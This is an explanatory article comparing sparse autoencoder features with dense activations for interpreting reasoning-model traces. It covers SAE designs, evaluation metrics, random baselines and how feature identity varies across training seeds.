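# Sparse dictionary features and dense activations as ways to inspect reasoning models

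## Dense vectors, sparse codes and the stages of a reasoning trace

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. At each piece, its internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, nearly all of them nonzero. Researchers who want to know why a model wrote what it wrote can study this list directly, as a dense activation, or first use a feature dictionary to translate it into a sparse code. A feature dictionary is a large set of learned, numbered directions called features, and the sparse code lists the few that are active and how strongly. Comparing the two is especially interesting for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, because researchers can ask what inside the model drives each stage of the thinking.

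### What a model holds at each token

The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as two parts that work in turn. The attention part moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of the current one. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their results back into it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token, the model emits one token, and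 the cycle starts again.

An activation vector, or activation for short, is the value of such a vector at one token and one layer. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a non-linear function (often one that turns negative values into zero) and outputs a single number. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret.

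### What "driving a stage" means

A reasoning model runs through the same cycle for longer. In an example from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025), a model generates about 1,500 tokens to convert one point to polar coordinates. The text it writes along the way is called its reasoning trace. Galichin and colleagues noticed that such traces repeatedly use words that people use when deliberating, and they sorted these moments into uncertainty ("perhaps"), exploration ("alternatively") and reflection ("however"). The words may not match the computation that produced them. The degree to which they match is called chain-of-thought faithfulness, and doubts about it are one reason to inspect the model's internals.

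Here is an invented trace, for the problem "A train leaves at 9:40 and covers 150 km at 60 km/h. When does it arrive?"

| Step | What the model writes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the travel time, and then I add it to 9:40. | Set-up |
| 2 | 150 / 60 = 2.5, so the trip takes 2 hours 50 minutes and the train arrives at 12:30. | Computation |
| 3 | Wait, is 2.5 hours really 2 hours 50 minutes? | Doubt |
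| 4 | No. Half an hour is 30 minutes, so back to the travel time: 2 hours 30 minutes. | Backtracking |
| 5 | 9:40 plus 2 hours 30 minutes is 12:10. The train arrives at 12:10. | Answer |

A reasoning trace can be divided into tokens, steps or stages. A step is a sentence or a line; *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at punctuation and line breaks. A stage is one or more steps that do the same job, and the human reader, not the model, names it. The choice of unit matters because activations exist per token, while the interesting events mostly span several tokens. Yang and colleagues object that a token-level description mixes what a step adds with everything it carries over from earlier steps.

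The components that drive the doubt stage are the parts of the model (features, neurons, attention heads, directions in the residual stream) that made it write step 3 instead of going straight to the answer 12:30. The model produces each token from its activation at the previous token, so "Wait" comes from the activation at the full stop after "12:30". A component that becomes active only once "Wait" is in the text cannot have caused that word, though it may well drive what follows.

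Researchers also have a lot of data to search. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a stage of forty tokens produces more than five million numbers in the residual stream alone. Researchers have methods for finding the layer and token where a computation happens, but as Yang and colleagues point out, knowing the location does not tell them what the model is processing there.

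### One vector in two descriptions

Suppose that the model's activations had only two dimensions, and that a dictionary held three directions, each of length 1:

- d1 = (1, 0)
- d2 = (0, 1)
- d3 = (0.6, 0.8)

If the activation at the full stop after "12:30" is (1.2, 1.6), both coordinates of the dense vector are non-zero. The activation is twice feature 3's direction, (0.6, 0.8), so its sparse code is feature 3 at strength 2, with features 1 and 2 at zero.

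Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the general form as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where x is the activation, each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant offset (zero in the toy case). The sign is ≈ because real dictionaries rebuild activations only roughly.

The code "feature 3 at strength 2" is only one way to rebuild the activation. The sums 1.2·d1 + 1.6·d2 and 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2 + 1·d3 work just as well, and once there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations do. Training builds a preference for few active features into the dictionary, and this preference picks one of them. The preference is an assumption about the model that can be wrong. If the earlier layers had written 1.2·d1 and 1.6·d2 to represent two unrelated things, the one-feature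 code would rebuild the activation perfectly but describe the wrong computation. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

Galichin and colleagues built a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. On average, 86 features (about one in 760) were active at once, and together they accounted for 68.5% of the variance in the activations.

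### Coordinates have numbers too

The coordinates of a dense vector have fixed labels, just as sparse features do, so anyone can plot "coordinate 2" or "feature 3" at every token of a trace. The difference is that we have no reason to expect each residual-stream coordinate to carry one meaning.

The toy vector is enough to show this. The activation is a row h = (1.2, 1.6), and the next layer multiplies it by weights W = (0.5, 0.25), so the layer receives 1.2 × 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.25 = 1. The matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the whole plane so that d3 lies along the first axis, and the activation becomes hQ = (2, 0). Rotating the weights to match gives QᵀW = (0.5, −0.25), and the layer still receives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.25) = 1. The general identity is (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) works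 out this identity for the matrices of a transformer (the standard design of language models) and confirms it numerically to machine precision.

In a full model, the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, including the first and the last. The normalisation step between layers, in its common modern form, does not invalidate this argument, because it divides a vector by its overall size, which a rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) states that the resulting invariance is exact.

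Two models can therefore compute the same function even though coordinate 2 is 1.6 in one and 0 in the other. Whatever an observer had inferred from coordinate 2 was not a fact about that function. When the three directions are rotated along with everything else, the sparse code stays the same, with feature 3 at strength 2. But rotation alone cannot replace the dictionary, because three directions cannot all lie on two axes. The rotation that made this activation sparse also turned d1 from (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8).

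In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. When they rotated a version of the model whose normalisation is unaffected by rotation, its loss barely changed from about 3.02. Models they trained with random rotations between the layers and the stream also learned as well as the ordinary one. The architecture therefore does not need special axes, but something in training creates them anyway. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. These results weaken the claim that stream coordinates are interchangeable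 in practice, but they give no reason to expect one meaning per coordinate, since a coordinate with unusual statistics can still mix many meanings.

In an MLP, by contrast, the non-linear function acts on each neuron's activation separately, so rotating the neuron axes would change what the network computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In such a basis, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, though the answer may not be simple.

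### Three ideas behind the dictionary

People who build sparse dictionaries claim that each direction in them has one meaning. That claim depends on three unsettled ideas.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space, and that how far the activation extends along a direction gives the strength of that feature. The network can use any non-linear computation to work out whether a sentence expresses doubt, as long as it represents the result linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a failed search for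 one direction doesn't rule out the others.

Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on Othello, linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linearity. When the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", meaning the current player's pieces and the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature definition and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

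A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known example in an image model is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers observe these responses, but calling the things unrelated is their interpretation, and it can be wrong if they have missed what the things share.

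Superposition, a proposed explanation, is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. In the toy dictionary, d1 and d3 overlap, so measuring the activation along d1 gives 1.2 even though feature 1 is inactive. This interference is tolerable when features are rarely active together, and high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

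Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a non-linear filter. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more than two, with some interference between them, when the features were mostly inactive. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this result generalises to real networks.

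Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) fit into two dimensions at right angles, yet each coordinate responds to both. Bricken and colleagues describe another way that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one on-off neuron serves four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Superposition is also disputed as an explanation for polysemantic neurons in real networks. Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong reading of the classic examples.

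### Readable, complete, causal

Suppose feature 3 is active at the full stop after "12:30", and someone calls it the model's "doubt feature". Using that name implies three separate claims, which are close to Bricken and colleagues' criteria for a good decomposition: people can describe when a feature is active, people can describe its downstream effects, and the features together account for much of what the layer does.

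Feature 3 is readable if a short description predicts, in text not used to write that description, when the feature is active. One trace shows very little, because the feature might be active at every full stop or after every time of day.

The active features may not capture the whole activation. They did in the toy case, but if the activation changes slightly to (1.2, 1.7) and only one feature is allowed, the best code is feature 3 at strength 2.08. This rebuilds (1.248, 1.664), leaving a reconstruction error of length 0.06. Even an error this small can matter, depending on how later layers use the activation. A later layer with weights (−40, 30) would receive 3 from the true activation and 0 from the rebuilt one. In Galichin and colleagues' dictionary, 31.5% of the variance is unexplained, and whatever drives a given stage could lie partly in that share.

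Only an intervention can show whether the feature causes anything. The experimenter removes feature 3 at that full stop, which turns (1.2, 1.6) into (0, 0), then lets the model continue and checks whether it still writes "Wait" and still finds its mistake. A model might stop writing "Wait" but still correct the time.

The dense activation is complete by definition because it is the whole state at that token and layer, and replacing it with another activation can change what the model writes. But a researcher cannot tell from (1.2, 1.6) what the model is doing. They still have to find a meaningful direction and test it in the same way as feature 3.

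## How a feature dictionary is trained and checked

Most feature dictionaries for language models are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small two-layer network that turns an activation into a sparse code and rebuilds the activation from it. To train one, researchers run a language model over a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE's weights, but not the language model's, until the reconstructions are close and the codes are sparse. In a typical recent case, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. Training each dictionary took 500 million tokens and about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

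Training rewards only close reconstruction and sparsity, without specifying what the features should mean. Researchers hope that meaningful features will emerge as a by-product.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The first layer of the SAE is the encoder, which computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_enc holds one offset per feature, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, computes

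x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and b_dec is the constant offset. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the standard training loss as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

With the toy directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both rebuild (1.2, 1.6) exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. Their absolute sums are 2.8 and 2. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.28 and 0.2, so training moves towards the second code. The penalty depends on the absolute sum, not on the number of active features. It is smaller for the one-feature code because the straight route to a point is shorter than a route along two axes.

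The penalty only works if every direction has a fixed length. Otherwise, training could double the length of d₃ and halve the strength of feature 3, which would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction. SAE training therefore keeps each column of the decoder at length 1.

Encoding is harder than decoding. Suppose the encoder's rows are copies of the three directions, with no offsets. For the activation (1.2, 1.6) it returns (1.2, 1.6, 2), because the activation overlaps with all three directions. The decoder turns this code into (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation. A good encoder must set features 1 and 2 to zero when feature 3 already accounts for the activation, using only one matrix multiplication and one simple function.

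The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.4, feature 3 at its true strength of 2 gives a penalty of 0.8 and no squared error. At strength 1.8, the penalty falls to 0.72 and the squared error rises to only 0.04, for a total of 0.76. Training therefore settles on 1.8 and leaves a reconstruction error of length 0.2, even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction.

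### Variants, dead features and transcoders

Several later designs avoid this shrinkage by enforcing sparsity in another way. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the toy encoder's output (1.2, 1.6, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), which keeps the correct feature at full strength. Because k fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK SAE to a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity and uses only squared error as the loss.

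TopK gives every token the same number of features, k, however complicated the token's activation is. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest feature outputs across a batch of n activations (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Token Scale*), so one token might use 40 features and another 200.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. It sets outputs below the threshold to zero and leaves outputs above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1.8, the toy encoder's output again becomes (0, 0, 2). An ordinary ReLU with an offset of −1.8 would also set the first two features to zero, but it would reduce feature 3 from 2 to 0.2.

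Matryoshka SAEs instead change the reconstruction task. The first block of features must reconstruct the activation on its own, and so must a series of larger blocks, each containing the one before, up to the whole dictionary. Because the first block must work without the later features, it has to capture general patterns. The later features can add detail. This is meant to prevent absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one that should also apply.

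All of these designs can produce dead features, which are never or almost never active. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal and tends to stay dead. Wang and colleagues use a common remedy, an extra loss term called AuxK that trains inactive features on the error that the active ones leave. Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a million. By that standard, only 0.1% of the features in their fully trained dictionaries were dead.

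A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it predicts an MLP's output y from the MLP's input x instead of reconstructing x. The transcoder's loss therefore begins with ‖y − ŷ‖² in place of ‖x − x̂‖². Suppose the MLP receives (1.2, 1.6) and adds (0, −1) to the residual stream. A transcoder could describe this with one feature whose encoder weights are (0.3, 0.4), which gives a strength of 1, and whose decoder direction is (0, −1). This feature links a pattern in the MLP's input to a pattern in its output, whereas an SAE feature for the same input would describe only the input.

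This makes transcoders attractive to researchers who want to follow a computation from one layer to the next. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also claims that transcoder features are easier to interpret than SAE features. However, most of the tests described below used SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues explicitly decline to extend their numbers to transcoders.

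### How a feature gets its label

Features come out of training without names. To name one, a researcher runs text through the language model and the encoder, collects the passages where the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. Doing this by hand for 73,728 features is impractical, so researchers usually use another language model.

Korznikov and colleagues followed a widely used procedure. They picked 200 features at random and, for each one, showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. The model wrote a short description of the feature, such as "math expressions". A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to predict which of 100 test passages activated the feature. Fifty did, at various strengths, and the other 50 were random passages that did not. The feature's label score is the share of correct predictions, so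 guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

Other scoring methods work on individual tokens. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses "fuzzing", in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In an older method, simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength at each token, and the predictions are compared with the real values. Simulation is a stricter test but requires much more computation.

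A high score shows that the description predicts the feature's activity on the test passages, but the description may still be too broad. For example, a feature might be active only where a writer doubts a calculation, and its description might be "mathematics". Random web passages rarely contain mathematics, so the judge could accept all of the active passages and reject nearly all of the inactive ones. The score would be close to 1 even though the description leaves out the doubt. The test would catch this error only if it included inactive passages that contain mathematics, such as calculations that the writer doesn't doubt.

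An accurate label may also describe only a surface pattern. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from a BatchTopK dictionary for Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and looked at ten passages that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of its passages shared a stable concept or function that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could not explain by itself. Only 17.2% passed. The share rose to 34.8% when they trained a dictionary on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens.

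### How much of the activation the dictionary keeps

Researchers also check the dictionary as a whole, starting with L0, the average number of features active at once. Raising L0 almost always improves reconstruction, but it makes the codes longer and harder for people to read. Comparing two dictionaries therefore means little unless they have a similar L0, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

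The usual measure of reconstruction is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation and the averages run over many tokens. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. At an L0 of 160, the fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.85 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

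Since even a small error can matter to later layers, researchers also put the reconstruction back into the model. They replace x with x̂ at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and measure the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Karvonen and colleagues turn the result into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

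H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. (Heap and colleagues define their score the other way round, as the share of the damage that remains.)

The score can make a dictionary look better than it is, because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the untouched model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The loss recovered is then (2.4 − 10) / (2.0 − 10) = 0.95. But a rise of 0.4 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability than before. This matters to someone who wants to explain why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" at one point, because the model with the reconstruction could have written something else there.

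Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of an SAE's error isn't random, so researchers can't assume it averages out. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error, and it predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in the error's length. A missing feature would make the error predictable in this way. If a dictionary has no direction for clock times, for example, the error at every clock time will contain that direction, and a linear map can detect it. They also found that larger dictionaries have large errors in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones.

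The second finding matters more for anyone who studies a single stage of reasoning, because variance explained and loss recovered are averages over a large body of text. If the errors concentrate in particular contexts and a bigger dictionary does not remove them, a good average is weak evidence that the error is small at one full stop in one trace. The researcher can and probably should measure the error at that token directly.

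### Does better reconstruction bring better features?

For several years, researchers justified most new SAE designs by showing that they reconstructed activations better at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because an infinitely large dictionary could hold one feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 without explaining anything about them.

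SAEBench tests the training goal on more than 200 SAEs from seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, for middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Its eight measures include the label score, loss recovered, sparse probing and RAVEL. Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or a few features. RAVEL tests whether a researcher can change one fact that the model uses without disturbing related ones. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than their rivals on the traditional measures, so someone choosing by reconstruction alone would have picked a different design. Yet in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200 they came first on five of the eight measures, and their advantage grew with dictionary size.

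Some of those five wins have since lost their value. Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of the measures that Matryoshka won, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), switch off the features most closely tied to one concept and check what happens to classifiers for that concept and for others. When Chanin set both measures to switch off 500 features, the scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. He also built artificial activations from a known set of features to compare each score with the truth. At its standard setting, TPP was unrelated to how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones (a rank correlation of −0.03). A perfect dictionary, made of the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained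 ones.

Sparse probing did much better: on the tasks most like real concepts, its score rose with the true quality of the dictionary, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. RAVEL gave consistent results when Chanin repeated it, but he could not check it against known features because his artificial data contain no facts to edit. So there is still evidence that better reconstruction does not always make a dictionary more useful, but it rests on fewer measures than before. The audit gives less support to claims about small improvements. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

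Korznikov and colleagues found a wider gap between reconstruction and recovery of the true features in synthetic data. They built activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average, and trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and the correct L0. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are identical. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained around 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK recovering 3 of the 3,200.

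They then made some features far rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

This test is severe because it packs 32 features into every dimension, but it is also unrealistically simple because its features occur independently. TopK's advantage may be specific to this test, since TopK did not stand out in the same way on real activations. The bias towards common features, however, follows from the loss itself. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to the average squared error, so giving it a direction of its own barely lowers the loss. A feature for doubting one's own arithmetic is probably rare in web text, and a dictionary trained on such text could miss it and still score well on every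 measure of reconstruction.

### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A good score on any of these measures would be more convincing if a dictionary with nothing to find scored badly. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared these versions of each model:

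- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all of its weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received fresh random noise in place of its usual vector.

Each main dictionary was a TopK SAE with k = 32 and 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the labels. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the random versions had clearly lower label scores,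 and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Loss recovered could not be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly whether or not its activations are replaced.

The most likely reason is that a random network still receives each token as a fixed vector, which the random layers transform without erasing. An SAE can then learn a feature for "file", and the label "the word 'file'" will be accurate even though it describes nothing the model learned. The noise control supports this explanation, since it removes the fixed token vectors and the label scores collapse.

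Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features, but remained low in random models. The dictionaries therefore differed in content, although the label scores did not reflect this.

Defenders of SAEs made much the same point. In an online discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant argued that single-token features are the easiest to label, because the rule "activates on this token" is easy to apply, and that they raise the average score for random models. Another participant recalled that Bricken and colleagues had run a random-weights control on a one-layer model in 2023. Bricken and colleagues also found many single-token features, such as one for "span", but could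 make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone has. Heap and colleagues do not dispute this conclusion, but argue only that a high average label score cannot establish it.

A dictionary for a random model could well contain a cleanly labelled feature for the token "Wait". So if researchers find such a feature in a trained reasoning model, its label score is not evidence that the feature is connected with doubt.

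### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the feature directions stay fixed at random values and only the rest of the SAE learns. In the frozen-encoder baseline, fixed random weights determine which inputs activate each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and lets training change each one as long as its cosine similarity to the original stays at least 0.8.

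These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs. "Causal editing" is the RAVEL score.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
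| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The average label score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The comparison is between the fully trained SAE and whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on one-feature probing but falls well behind on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons per measure across two models and three layers. The fully trained SAE was significantly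 better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for one-feature probing and in 20 for causal editing.

Some of the apparent ties may also come from blunt measures. A RAVEL score is the average of two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing at all should therefore score around 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines between 0.491 and 0.509, which suggests that none of the dictionaries was editing much. One-feature probing has a similar weakness. Chanin estimates that two single-run scores on this test need to differ by about 0.035 before anyone should believe the difference, and the gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder is 0.029. (Averaging over three runs, as Korznikov and colleagues did, helps somewhat.)

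The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still take on a component of 0.6 in a new direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline has room to learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of any given true feature, but a feature might be useful at a much lower similarity. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a new component of only about 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-feature probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These small losses under such a strict limit are the best evidence that scoring well on the two measures requires little learning of directions.

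Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues on a circuit that researchers had already mapped. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the circuit lets a model continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues tried to control this behaviour by changing only a few features, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to examine predictions about clinical trials, compares a trained SAE with a fully random dictionary that has the same number of features. The trained SAE scored higher on every measure.

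So trained dictionaries do contain something that random ones lack, at least where a test requires precise control over a known mechanism or compares them with a completely untrained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They advise training the frozen baselines alongside any new dictionary, on the same data, and comparing them on whichever measure is used to support the claim. The same control would suit claims about reasoning. If a researcher reports that a few features predict or produce backtracking, they should also test whether features from a dictionary with random directions do the same.

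## How stable a feature's index is

A dictionary does not change after training. Feature 4395 has the same encoder weights and decoder direction at every token of a reasoning trace, so a researcher can compare how often it is active in the doubt and computation stages and look for it in other traces.

A feature's index doesn't carry over to another dictionary. If you retrain the dictionary from a different random seed (the number that sets its random starting weights), index 4395 will belong to an unrelated feature, and the new dictionary may not contain the old direction at all. The same is true if the new dictionary has a different size or is trained on a different layer or version of the model.

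A feature's index is arbitrary because the order of the features has no effect on what an SAE computes. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the SAE's outputs unchanged. So a feature number in a paper identifies a feature only within the exact dictionary it came from. Whether another SAE learns the same direction under a different number is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how researchers match features.

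### Matching two dictionaries

Suppose dictionary A has the toy directions from before and a second training run produces dictionary B. These are the cosine similarities between their directions:

| | B1 = (0.8, 0.6) | B2 = (0, 1) | B3 = (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A2 = (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| A3 = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.28 |

The simplest rule matches each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B. With the usual similarity threshold of 0.7, all three features in A have a counterpart, but A1 and A3 share the same one, B1. One-to-one assignment uses each feature in B only once. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is A1 with B3, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1. A1's similarity to B3 is 0.6, below the threshold, so A1 now counts as unmatched.

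The choice of rule matters less in real dictionaries than it does here. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules produced sets of matched features that overlapped by about 98%.

### What a new seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

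These numbers are low but far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. Different training runs therefore do learn many of the same directions. But when Paulo and Belrose extended the experiment to nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

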